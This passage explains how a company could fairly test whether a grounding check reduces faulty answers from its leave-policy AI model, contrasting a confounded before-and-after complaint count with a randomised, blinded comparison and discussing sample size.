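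An operator can improve on a before-and-after figure without outside help. Suppose the leave company reports that complaints fell from 100 a week to 20 after it installed a grounding check. Its support team counted complaints rather than wrong answers, and the comparison month was one when the assistant had an older model and an incomplete set of documents. The newer model or the more complete documents could explain the whole drop.

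A fairer test would switch the check off for a random share of conversations over the same weeks. Reviewers who don't know which conversations had the check would then label answers from both groups as the users received them. This still takes a lot of labelling, because small samples can mislead. Finding 10 faulty answers in 1,000 without the check and four in 1,000 with it would be a 60% reduction, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. With 10,000 answers in each group and the same rates, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a difference. The company would also have to decide whether it can justify leaving some employees without the check, which is easier for questions about carrying over leave than about medicines.
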